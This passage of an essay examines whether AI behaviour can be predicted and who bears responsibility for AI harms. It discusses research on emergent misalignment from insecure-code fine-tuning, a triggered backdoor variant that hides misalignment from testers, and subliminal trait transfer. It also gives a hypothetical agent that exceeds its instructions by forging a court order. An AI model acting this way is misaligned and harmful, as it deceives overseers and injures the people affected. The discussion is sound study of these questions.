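A scaling law with steady inputs would not produce this. If a developer multiplies its computing power by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly fall gets smaller. Something must have changed, such as the training method, the data or the rate at which OpenAI was adding computing power. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI most likely failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity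 As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

The break should greatly reduce confidence in forecasts of what models will be like by a certain date. Extending the earlier trend from February to November 2026 would have predicted a fall in loss of about 0.017, whereas the fitted rate implies about 0.117. The break should reduce confidence much less in forecasts like the one for GPT-4, which concerned a single run and relied on smaller runs with the same method. The law can still hold within each run even if the method changes between runs. Outsiders cannot check whether the law held, because OpenAI published the losses by date. Raschka would like to see them plotted against the computing power used.

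Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not be enough to predict what a model can do. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark about OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. That stage can make a large difference. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

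### Bad code and bad advice

Developers often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model eight selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what the user could do about boredom. About 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including some that said AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. In the version of the work published in *Nature* in 2026, the rate for the more capable GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The researchers had picked the questions, so these rates don't apply to conversation in general.

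They called the effect emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that it did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. In the educational examples, the code was just as flawed, but the user had asked for it for a good reason, such as a class on computer security. The effect apparently depended on the kind of assistant that would write such code without being asked. Someone could have read all 6,000 examples and correctly predicted that the model would write insecure code, without suspecting that it would recommend an overdose to a bored user.

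Before publication, Betley's group gave other AI safety researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, who led the group, reported that these researchers found the real results highly surprising. The ratings are useful evidence because the researchers gave them before learning which results were real, and people who already know a result tend to think they would have guessed it. But this isn't a clean test of how well people can predict a model's behaviour from knowing how it was built. OpenAI had not published how it trained GPT-4o, so the researchers knew only the last step of its training.

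The effect can also stay hidden. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Its answers on other subjects were also misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

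Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI found an internal feature of misaligned models that was also active on text about morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a model misaligned, and weakening it removed the misalignment. A common explanation is therefore that pretraining leaves a model able to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on sabotaged code favours the malicious ones. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead attributes the misalignment to fine-tuning eroding the model's earlier safety training. Any such erosion would have to depend on the content of the examples, since fine-tuning on secure code did not make models misaligned.

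The explanation in terms of characters makes sense of the educational control, and it gives a developer a reason to worry about any data in which the assistant behaves like a scoundrel. It does not by itself predict how far the behaviour will spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports more progress on that prediction. When researchers trained all of a model's layers, a single curve accounted for 97% of the variation in how far a behaviour spread beyond the training subject, across models and set-ups. Behaviour spread further when they trained only the bottom three layers than when they trained only the top three. A developer could limit the damage by, for example, training only later layers, which in some cases let the model learn the intended task without unsafe behaviour elsewhere.

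### A love of owls, passed on in numbers

Reading the training data helps predict a model's behaviour only if a person can see what is in the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that was not purely numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time after it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example from a student whose teacher was obsessed with cats: "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

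The researchers repeated the experiment, replacing the teacher that had a harmless preference for owls with one that had become misaligned by learning to write insecure code. They also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

The transfer generally failed when the teacher and student came from different original models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected another GPT-4.1 nano but not a Qwen model. This suggests the numbers do not contain a message about owls that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a teacher and student start from the same weights, and each takes a small enough training step, imitating the teacher on any input cannot move the student away from the teacher.

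A model with two weights, y = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, shows why. Suppose the teacher and the student both start with weights 1 and 0, and the teacher then learns to answer 6 when both inputs are 2, which moves its weights to 2 and 1. The student never sees that example and learns only to copy the teacher's answer to the inputs 1 and 0, which is 2. This raises the student's first weight to 2, so its answer when both inputs are 2 rises from 2 to 4, closer to the teacher's 6. If the student instead starts with weights 4 and −2, copying the same answer lowers its first weight to 2, and its answer when both inputs are 2 falls from 4 to 0, further from the teacher's.

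The theorem lets a developer predict that training on another model's output is less risky if that model has a different origin, but not which traits will pass or how strongly. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs fewer computing resources because it trains a small addition to the original weights and leaves those weights unchanged. If that is right, whether a language model picks up a love of cats depends on an engineering choice that most people would consider irrelevant. LoRA can't fully explain the effect, though, because Cloud and colleagues also found it in small networks for reading handwritten digits, which they trained without LoRA.

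Some methods can now detect a hidden trait in data before a model is trained on it. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tested one that runs the data through the model before training, averages the resulting activity and adds this average to the model's activity while it answers questions. For data that secretly promoted pandas, the method predicted that a Qwen model would favour them 23.2% of the time after training. The actual figure was 63.4%, so the prediction was far too low, but searches of the data for suspicious words or meanings had predicted 0%. According to *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), other researchers have suggested that a teacher model's data may encode a specific direction in the network's activity, which could help to predict when a hidden trait will transfer.

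### Forecasting a training run

In 2026 several groups created formal tests in which people or AI systems must predict the outcome of fine-tuning before seeing it. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest, which has more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 sets of training data and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery and deception. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a certain model on certain data will make a certain misbehaviour clearly more common than harmless fine-tuning would. To find the answers, the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave each one 200 multiple-choice questions on each kind of misbehaviour.

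Leading language models did badly as forecasters. On a set of questions where half the answers were yes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, which is about as accurate as random guessing. Models that forecast the effects of their own training did worse than chance at ranking the cases.

Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the task into steps. One AI system reads the data and writes a report on anything corrupting in it. Another scores how strongly the data pushes towards each misbehaviour. A simple formula then combines each score with how often that misbehaviour had emerged in earlier training runs and how often the model already showed it. This forecaster was right 69.7% of the time on models stronger than any used to build it. Given a random case in which the misbehaviour emerged and another in which it did not, it would give the first a higher probability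 about 80% of the time.

The formula relied almost entirely on how badly the data pushed the model in its worst direction, whatever that was, so it is better at predicting that something will go wrong than what will go wrong. The test is also easier than real life in some ways, because the researchers wrote much of the flawed data themselves and multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute for long conversations. When the researchers used the forecaster's scores to remove suspicious examples from a real data set, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether they behaved better in open conversation.

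Hunter and colleagues tested finer-grained predictions. They trained models to show more of one of 24 traits and measured how the other 23 changed. The side effects were often odd. Training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training for virtue ethics made them more spiteful. The table shows how well different methods predicted the side effects of training on example answers. A score of 1 means the method ranked the side effects perfectly, and 0 means it was no help.

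| Basis for the forecast | Correlation with the result |
|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
| Telling the model in its prompt to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Judgement of Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |

The side effects of training depended on the method as well as the trait being trained. Rewarding a model for showing a trait produced quite different side effects from giving it examples to copy, with a correlation of only 0.42 between the two sets of side effects. The researchers ran each combination once, so some of the difference may be due to chance. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) notes that even identical set-ups can lead to substantially different results.

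The best forecasts came from watching similar systems. Hunter and colleagues did best by training another model in the same way, Chen and colleagues used the results of earlier runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to hundreds of smaller models. Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning only from a description of the experiment, did about half as well as a trial run on another model. Knowing how a system was built lets a developer identify which earlier systems are similar enough to learn from, but most of the prediction then comes from how those systems behaved.

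### Why good averages are compatible with bad surprises

Averages are easier to predict partly because rare faults barely affect them. If a fault raises a model's loss by 5 on one prompt in a million, its average loss rises by only 0.000005. Even in OpenAI's slow years, the average loss fell by over 4,000 times that amount annually. A developer could forecast it to four decimal places without knowing that the fault existed.

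Forecasts of rare failures are poor. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) defined risk as the probability that a model's answer would begin with a forbidden token. For eleven models, it used 44 prompts to estimate the highest risk in a much larger set. For every model, the typical forecast was too low for at least some sizes of the larger set. At its worst, it was too low by a factor of 5 for one Google model and by a factor of 246 for a bigger one. The study found no general tendency for larger models to be more or less predictable.

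There are exceptions in both directions. Hunter and colleagues say that training shapes behaviour fairly reliably in situations like those in the training data, so a developer who trains a model to refuse requests for bomb recipes can expect it to refuse most of them. The average loss, however, did not follow the trend of 2022 to 2025. Predictions are generally most reliable for quantities that people have measured many times under similar conditions, which by definition excludes new dispositions.

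People usually blame someone for a particular harm to a particular person. If a shop fine-tunes a chatbot on its old customer emails and the chatbot tells a customer to mix bleach with ammonia, a correct forecast that the average error would fall neither excuses the shop nor shows that it knew of the danger. The shop meets the epistemic condition for responsibility if it knew, or should have known, that the chatbot might give dangerous advice. Averages do matter when the rate of harm is known, as when a company puts driverless cars on the road knowing roughly how many crashes to expect per million miles. But a company can only know that rate after a lot of driving.

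What a developer should have known also changes as research advances. In 2024 almost nobody would have blamed a company for failing to foresee that fine-tuning on insecure code could make a chatbot malicious. Since 2025 a company that fine-tunes on careless or dishonest examples has had good reason to expect problems, even if it can't predict which ones. Chen and colleagues' forecaster is wrong about three times in ten, which is too often to settle whether a model is safe. It may still be accurate enough that developers have a duty to investigate its warnings, just as people should respond to a smoke alarm even though most alarms are false.

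## Moral arguments: does opacity leave no one responsible?

An AI system may hurt someone in a way nobody predicted, even if its developer investigated every warning and tested it carefully. Many philosophers think no one is responsible in such a case, because no one meets both the control condition and the epistemic condition. Others think many people are responsible. The two groups disagree less about how AI works than about how much a person must be able to predict before it is fair to hold them responsible.

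### Matthias's argument

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, usually in a manual, and a buyer who uses it accordingly takes over both control and responsibility. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, in the sense that people know how to use it and what to expect from it. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

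No one can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own rules while in use. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it.
2. A person has enough control over a machine only if they can predict what it will do.
3. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do.
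4. So none of them has enough control over it.
5. So it is unjust to hold any of them responsible for what it does.

Matthias concludes that society must either give up learning machines or face a responsibility gap. He thinks giving them up is unrealistic, because simpler programs cannot handle tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis.

One of his examples is a set of lifts in an office tower that learn by trial and error where people will want them. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, they might learn to wait there when idle, and they would have to unlearn this afterwards. One day the system leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and somebody loses a lot of money. The manufacturer points out that the lifts have changed their settings since it installed them, so it could neither predict nor prevent the delay.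 It may have a proof that the average waiting time will eventually reach its minimum, but such a proof doesn't limit the number of long waits before then. The building's manager only switched the lifts on.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined a weapon that decides to bomb soldiers who are trying to surrender. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), Oimann and Tollon summarise his view that such a machine has too little autonomy to be responsible itself but enough to clear its developers and commanders. A commander who sends it out knowing that it may misjudge a surrender has still made a choice, but Sparrow argues that the more the weapon selects its own targets, the less its attacks are the commander's doing. He called for a ban, partly to avoid this responsibility gap. Matthias had dismissed that option as unrealistic.

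### Foreseeing an event and foreseeing a kind of harm

The argument works only if "predict" means the same thing in steps 2 and 3. Step 3 is plausible if "predict" means predicting particular events. The manufacturer cannot predict that the lifts will strand this executive on this floor next Tuesday. But people do not normally need that sort of foresight to be responsible. A farmer who puts an aggressive bull in a field with a public footpath cannot predict which walker it will injure, or when. The farmer is still to blame for the injury, because the farmer knew what kind of harm to expect and chose where the bull would graze.

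The lift manufacturer is in much the same position. Matthias himself argues that machines that learn by trial and error are bound to make errors, so a manufacturer that understands its own product knows that some passengers will wait too long. It could add an ordinary rule, outside the part that learns, which sends the nearest lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. The rule would give it control over long waits without any ability to predict them. So step 2 is false if it requires the prediction of particular events. (The executive could also have walked down.)

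Matthias anticipates some of this in a footnote. He allows that a manufacturer can make statistical predictions, for example that 97% of lifts will operate within 1% of their best performance, but he says this is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help answer the question of responsibility. He is right that it is no guarantee, but we still hold drunk drivers responsible when they crash, even though most drunk drivers get home safely.

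In another footnote he grants that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning in the manual. He calls this a different point, and adds that there may have been no safe system to sell instead. The point is different only if the blame has to be for the half-hour wait itself. An executive who learned that the company knew about the long waits and kept quiet would probably feel they had found someone to blame. If there was no safer system, that may justify selling the lifts with a warning, but it does not show that the company lacked knowledge or control.

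His example of a cancer test has a similar problem. The system learns to recognise lung cancer cells in places that have no senior pathologist. Its programmers deliberately made it err towards false alarms, because a missed cancer is worse. Matthias thinks the programmers are not responsible when it wrongly tells a healthy patient that they have cancer, because they did the best anyone could with its known limitations. He may be right, but then they are blameless because the risk was worth taking. Everyone had predicted false alarms, so the case does not show that unpredictability removes responsibility.

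This leaves harm of a kind that nobody had reason to expect. How common such harm is depends on how broadly one describes a "kind", because any harm is foreseeable under a broad enough description and unforeseeable under a narrow enough one. In 2024 any chatbot developer could foresee that a chatbot might give harmful advice, but almost none could foresee that training it on insecure code would make it malicious.

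A reasonable test is whether foreseeing the harm under that description would have given a careful person something to do about it. Someone who foresees that passengers may wait a very long time can set a limit on waiting, but someone who foresees only that something may go wrong has no particular precaution to take, except perhaps not selling the product at all.

### Learning after sale

Matthias says that prediction is impossible "in principle", and he has a good reason in the case of a machine that learns in use. Suppose the program that converts yards to feet kept learning after the developer sold it, and a customer wrongly told it that 2 yards make 8 feet. Under the training rule described earlier, its weight would go from 3 to 3.8 in one step. The developer wrote that rule but could not have known the new weight, because nobody can know in advance what every customer will type.

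Many current models are opaque, but their developers fix the weights before release and so can test exactly the system that customers will use. These developers can't use the lift manufacturer's excuse that the machine had changed. They can still say that their tests did not reveal the problem. Sometimes this is a good excuse, since tests cover a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. But if an obvious test would have found the fault, the developer should have known about it.

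Fixed weights also make the decision to release the model more important. The lifts adjusted themselves at all hours with nobody watching, whereas people decide whether to release a model, usually with time to think. They may not understand the model, but they fully control whether to sell it. The responsibility gap is therefore smaller for such systems, and much of the responsibility rests on a decision that people made before any harm occurred.

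AI agents bring back part of Matthias's problem. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent may act on many instructions at once, some from the company that deployed it and some from the user. The model's own output, its tools, other agents and sensor data can also influence what it does next. So even if the weights never change, the developer cannot test the agent in every setting where it will work. The developer therefore passes part of the control over the agent to its environment, as Matthias wrote of programmers and learning machines.

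*The AI Criminal Mastermind* concludes that users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over an agent, so it may commit a crime for which no one is responsible. But responsibility doesn't require complete control. Nobody has complete control over a car on an icy road, or over an employee, yet people are still responsible for driving too fast and for hiring a known thief as a cashier. Similarly, a company that lets an agent use its bank account controls that access, even though it may not control each payment.

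A better reason to worry about agents is that the knowledge and control that responsibility requires may exist but be divided among different people. The developer knows how it built and tested the model but often doesn't know where others will use it, while the company that deploys the agent knows the setting but little about the model.

### When ignorance is someone's fault

People can be to blame for not knowing something, like the gym employee who threw away the treadmill's instructions. Philosophers often explain such cases by tracing the blame back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver who cannot steer at the moment of the crash can still be to blame for it, because they could have decided earlier to stop drinking. Similarly, developers who cannot predict what their system will do may have chosen to skip a test, or to release the system before anyone had looked at the results.

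Peter Königs thinks that choices like these account for all the supposed gaps. According to Da Silva's *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), Königs calls the gaps a "philosophical mirage" and attributes the harm AI causes to recklessness or malice by developers or users.

This can't be right about every case, because careful people sometimes cause harm. Tracing has another limit, which Manuel Vargas described in 2005. We can trace blame to an earlier choice only if the person could have foreseen the result at that time. Vargas imagined a boy who sets out to become a jerk because jerks seem popular with girls. He succeeds, and decades later he sacks some employees with great cruelty, without realizing it. At fifteen he could hardly have foreseen that. Defenders of tracing reply that he could have foreseen treating people badly in general, and that this is enough.

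Their reply again depends on how broadly the harm is described. Tracing can show that a developer is to blame for a kind of harm that was foreseeable when it made its choices, even if the particular accident was surprising. But there is no earlier fault to trace back to if nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm, or if the developer made every earlier choice with reasonable care.

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that opacity is usually a choice. Somebody decided that the system was good enough for its purpose, and they must have had reasons. People can ask what those reasons were, which alternatives the developers rejected and how they tested the result. They can demand that the developers keep enough records to reproduce what the system did. Kroll says that calling a system's effects unforeseeable "pre-apologizes" for its failures. Doctors still have to meet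 a standard of care, even though they cannot foresee the outcome of every treatment. Kroll considers it malpractice for a company to apply machine learning to a pile of data without asking what the result should capture, and then say that no one can understand it.

His example is a credit model that learns that well-dressed borrowers repay their loans. People can see what is wrong with this without following the model's calculations, since nice clothes do not make a person creditworthy and anyone can borrow a suit. A developer that had checked what the model relied on would have rejected the model.

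Kroll's argument rules out many bad excuses, but the records he wants mainly show what developers intended and what they thought to check. Betley and colleagues had every example of insecure code used in training, and the result still surprised other researchers. Kroll concedes that no audit is guaranteed to uncover a system's whole mechanism. He was also writing before today's language models, about software built for a specific purpose. A bank can check whether a credit model is fit for deciding on loans, but it is much less clear what would count as checking that a general chatbot is fit for whatever its users may ask.

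### Four gaps

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "responsibility", which can refer to blame, explanation or duty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four problems:

- **The culpability gap:** nobody deserves blame for a wrong, because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. A self-driving car might crash in a way that neither the driver, nor the manufacturer, nor the suppliers of its software and data could have predicted or prevented alone.
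- **The moral accountability gap:** people cannot explain to each other why they acted as they did. A doctor who relies on diagnostic software may be unable to give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
- **The public accountability gap:** citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency. When a benefits office automates its decisions, much of the discretion passes from the official who meets the claimant to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies.
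- **The active responsibility gap:** the people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or they lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. An IT manager may sincerely believe that the effects of a product on its users' privacy are someone else's business.

Opacity plays a different part in each. The doctor's difficulty comes mostly from how the network works, so better interpretability might solve it. A claimant may get no explanation because a contractor treats its software as a trade secret, even if the software is simple. Interpretability would not help the IT manager, who needs better training or different management. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore distrust purely technical remedies and propose designing the whole arrangement of people and machines for meaningful human control.

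Da Silva objects to treating all four as one phenomenon. He defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories can assign to people and how much strong intuitions support. A doctor who learned to explain every diagnosis would close the second gap, but a patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis might still have nobody to blame and no redress. This is a fair warning against assuming that an explanation settles everything, but it isn't a reason to stop distinguishing the four, since a patient with a correct diagnosis may still be owed reasons for it.

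Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also criticise people who think the culpability gap is real but harmless. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They think it can accept AI accidents too, as long as the makers reduce the overall risk, keep the risk to each person low and make failures as rare as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes an agreed standard of reasonable care, and that AI has none. Engineers can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear, whereas Chen and colleagues' forecaster of misbehaviour was right only about seven times in ten.

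### Many hands

Organisations produced responsibility gaps long before anyone used machine learning. Da Silva uses an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a ferry sank in the English Channel in March 1987 and nearly two hundred people drowned. An official inquiry found that the company was extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault to punish. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible.

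A group can even do something that every member opposes. Pettit's example is a committee voting on a pay cut, but the same could happen when three directors decide whether to release a medical chatbot. Suppose they have agreed to release it if a majority answers yes to each of three questions.

| Director | Is it accurate enough? | Will doctors catch its errors? | Are the warnings clear? | Would this director release it? |
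|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but the company releases it |

If the chatbot harms a patient, each director can point to an honest vote and say that they would not have released it. (On the approach that Jiang and Naumov suggest, one would go on to ask who adopted this way of voting.)

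Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the gap attributed to AI is really one of these older problems. According to Llorca Albareda's 2024 summary of the argument, the gap seems new only because AI systems appear to act on their own and so to take control away from people. If these systems can't be responsible for what they do, only people are left, each with a little control, and this is the problem of many hands. If they can, people and machines together form a group that can be responsible as a group, as many think a company can. AI does add new things to be responsible for, such as huge databases and the criteria used in training, and many more systems in more areas of life.

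Opacity can raise doubts about responsibility even when only one person is involved, although most AI harms involve many. Suppose a woman working alone collects photographs of mushrooms, trains a network on them and sells the resulting app. The app identifies a death cap as edible because the edible mushrooms in her photographs were usually lying in a basket, and so was this one. Any doubt about her responsibility would not be due to the number of people involved. Most people would probably say that she is responsible, because anyone who sells such an app should expect it to make deadly mistakes. But this conclusion depends on her foresight, which Llorca Albareda's argument does not establish.

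Opacity also limits what an investigation can find out. After the ferry disaster, investigators established that the ship had sailed with its bow doors open and that the man who should have closed them was asleep. Different people already knew the relevant facts, and the investigators only had to collect them. If a language model does something terrible, investigators could interview everyone who worked on it and still not learn why. Opacity therefore makes the problem of many hands worse, because no one knows some of what investigators need to find out.

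### Answering for harm without fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), thinks that when AI causes harm there are usually too many responsible people, not too few. He is concerned with answerability, which means owing others an account of one's part in what happened. In his view a person is answerable for a harm if two clauses are true of them:

- **Causation:** they caused the harm or contributed to it.
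- **Obligation:** they had a duty to guard against that type of harm.

Neither clause mentions fault. Kiener illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child in an accident he could not have foreseen. The driver still meets both clauses, because he caused the death and every driver has a duty to guard against hitting people. The child's parents may ask him to account for what happened, and he owes them a reply, even if it is short, perhaps only that he did his best and could not have prevented it. If he shrugged and drove on, he would be treating them with contempt.

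Many philosophers disagree. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgement. Kiener argues against this view using John Gardner's idea that a reason persists when someone fails to act on it. If a parent has good reason to take the children to the beach today but can't, that becomes a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to say sorry. The driver's reason to keep pedestrians safe likewise becomes a reason to do the next best thing after the accident, which includes answering to the parents. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as a proof.

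He then applies the two clauses to a self-driving car. Carol wrote software that speeds the car up when its sensors report a clear road, and the sensors sometimes mistake a brief gap in fog for one. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan both contributed to it and had a duty to guard against crashes, so both are answerable. Any testers, designers, regulators and managers who contributed are answerable too.

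On this view, opacity excuses nobody from answering, since neither clause requires a person to understand the mechanism or predict the crash. Kiener sees a different difficulty, which is that too many people are answerable to hold them all to account, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. This may be less of a dilemma than he suggests, because he also says that people who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first. Victims could then approach people in order of how much they contributed, which would not be arbitrary.

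The obligation clause is harder to apply when the harm is new. The developer of a chatbot that turned malicious after training on insecure code had a duty to guard against this if the relevant type of harm is "harmful advice", but nobody had such a duty before 2025 if the type is "malice caused by training on insecure code". So Kiener also has to say how broadly to define types of harm, although he asks less of the answerable person than a theory of blame would.

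This sort of answer may not satisfy the victims. They may want someone to admit their part in what happened, explain it, and assure them that it won't happen to anyone else. They may also want money, or to see someone punished. The lorry driver can do much of this. He can tell the parents that the child ran out from between two parked cars. But suppose Carol's car had sped up because of something in its neural network that no one can identify. She could admit her part and describe the care she took, but she could not tell the family why the car sped up or promise that another one won't do the same.

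Kiener says that answering does not require a detailed report of what happened, so people can still be answerable when a system is opaque. But answers without that detail may disappoint, since a family could receive sincere apologies from six companies and still not know why their daughter died.

Some critics object that blame is still missing. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is both absent and needed. For example, no one is responsible for the movements of the planets, but this is not a gap because no one needs to be. He thinks that once people can demand answers from each other, it is unclear what more they would need from blame. If an inquiry finds fault, they can still blame whoever was at fault.

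This is convincing about real accidents. Parents who wanted to see a blameless driver punished would be asking for a scapegoat. It is less convincing as a guide to running an industry. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that people who can always avoid blame have less incentive to make their systems safe, and a large company loses very little by apologizing. Legal liability may supply some of the incentive, but then the company is careful because it might have to pay, rather than because it is answerable.

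### The case for a remaining gap

On Da Silva's definition, there is a responsibility gap when the responsibility people bear falls short of what the wrong seems to call for, so a defender of the gap can accept that people bear some responsibility. He favours Johannes Himmelreich's three conditions for a gap: something with at least a minimal capacity to act does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human being who did the same thing would be responsible.

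AI agents may well meet these conditions. Suppose the manager of a letting agency tells an AI agent to use only lawful means to persuade a tenant to leave by the end of the month. The agent forges a court order, and the frightened tenant moves out. A clerk who did this would be guilty of forgery. The manager may have been careless in trusting the agent, and the developer careless in testing it, but neither forged anything or wanted to. The tenant can blame them for carelessness but has nobody to blame for the forgery.

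*No One to Blame* (2026) gives a reason to think that engineers cannot remove this shortfall. It distinguishes opacity from moral incapacity, which it regards as permanent. The machine has no consciousness and no concept of punishment, and it cannot learn from sanctions. An adviser on AI strategy interviewed for the paper thought punishment was probably the wrong response to a machine that nobody can rehabilitate.

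Developers do sanction a model in a sense, since they use rewards and penalties to change its behaviour during training. But the tenant who wants the forger punished presumably wants more than an adjustment to its weights. If the agent's moral incapacity creates the shortfall in responsibility, making the agent perfectly transparent would not remove it. Opacity matters here mainly because it gives the manager and the developer a better excuse for failing to foresee the forgery.

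A sceptic can reply that the agent is only a tool, and that tools do not commit forgery. A storm that destroys a house leaves no responsibility gap, because nobody reasonably expects to find someone responsible for the wind. If the agent is like the storm, careless people caused the tenant's harm, and there is nothing to blame anyone for beyond their carelessness. This reply is easier to accept when a lift is late than when a machine has written a false document to deceive a particular person. The strength of the case for a gap therefore depends on how closely the agent's behaviour resembles human action, which is likely to vary between systems.

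Opacity can also hide guilt. A manager who wants the tenant out by any means could give the agent a vague instruction, hope it acts wrongly and later claim to be shocked. That manager is to blame, but may be hard to tell apart from an honest one. Ignorance excuses a manager only if it was real, so an investigator has to be able to check. Kroll's records would help, since they could include the exact instructions and any warnings the manager had seen.

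*The AI Criminal Mastermind* is about agents that have too many people around them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) focuses more on agents that have no one, for example because the owner has died while the agent goes on working, or is hiding behind anonymous shell companies or a decentralised network. It recommends finding ways to hold the agent itself, or some entity associated with it, accountable. Such cases are serious for victims, but they don't show that no one was ever responsible. The dead owner may have been to blame for leaving the agent running, and the hidden owner is to blame now, though the victims cannot reach either of them.

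Oimann and Tollon think that a similar distinction, between being responsible and holding someone responsible, underlies much of the debate. Some philosophers believe that facts such as a person's control and knowledge determine whether they are responsible, and that blame should follow those facts. Others, following Peter Strawson's 1962 work, believe that the human practice of resenting, blaming and forgiving makes people responsible. Oimann and Tollon found writers in the first group on both sides of the debate about responsibility gaps, but none in the second group who believed in a gap.

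If practices determine who is responsible, a society can close a responsibility gap by changing its practices. But a general habit of blaming toddlers would not make toddlers responsible, and theories of this sort usually add that blame has to be fitting. Surveys of whom people blame could help to settle who is responsible if practices determine it, but otherwise they show only what people think.

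John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and thinks that people should sometimes leave them open. If two patients need the last ventilator, any choice will be terrible for someone, and the doctor who makes it may suffer for years. Danaher argues that delegating such choices to a machine can be better even if no one is then responsible for the result, partly because machines feel no anguish. But somebody has to decide which patients the machine will favour. The family of the patient who died could reasonably ask that person for their reasons, so delegation may spare the doctor without leaving a gap.

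These positions differ over which condition of responsibility opacity defeats, and for whom.

| Position | What opacity defeats | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Control, because no one can predict the machine | Makers and operators of machines that learn in use |
| Sparrow | Control over the weapon's choice of targets | Developers and commanders |
| Königs | Neither condition, because harm comes from recklessness or malice | No one |
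| Kroll | Neither condition, because opacity is usually a choice | No one who designs or runs the system, though outsiders may be unable to check it |
| Simpson and Müller | Sometimes both conditions, which is acceptable if the risk is low and fair | People who took reasonable precautions |
| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | Control and foresight, and also the ability to explain oneself | Designers, users and regulators, and professionals and public agencies that rely on AI |
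| Llorca Albareda | Individual control, as in any case of many hands | Each person separately, though perhaps not the group |
| Kiener | Possibly the conditions for blame, but not those for answerability | No one who contributed to a type of harm they had a duty to guard against |
| *The AI Criminal Mastermind* | Complete control | Users, developers, deployers and third parties |
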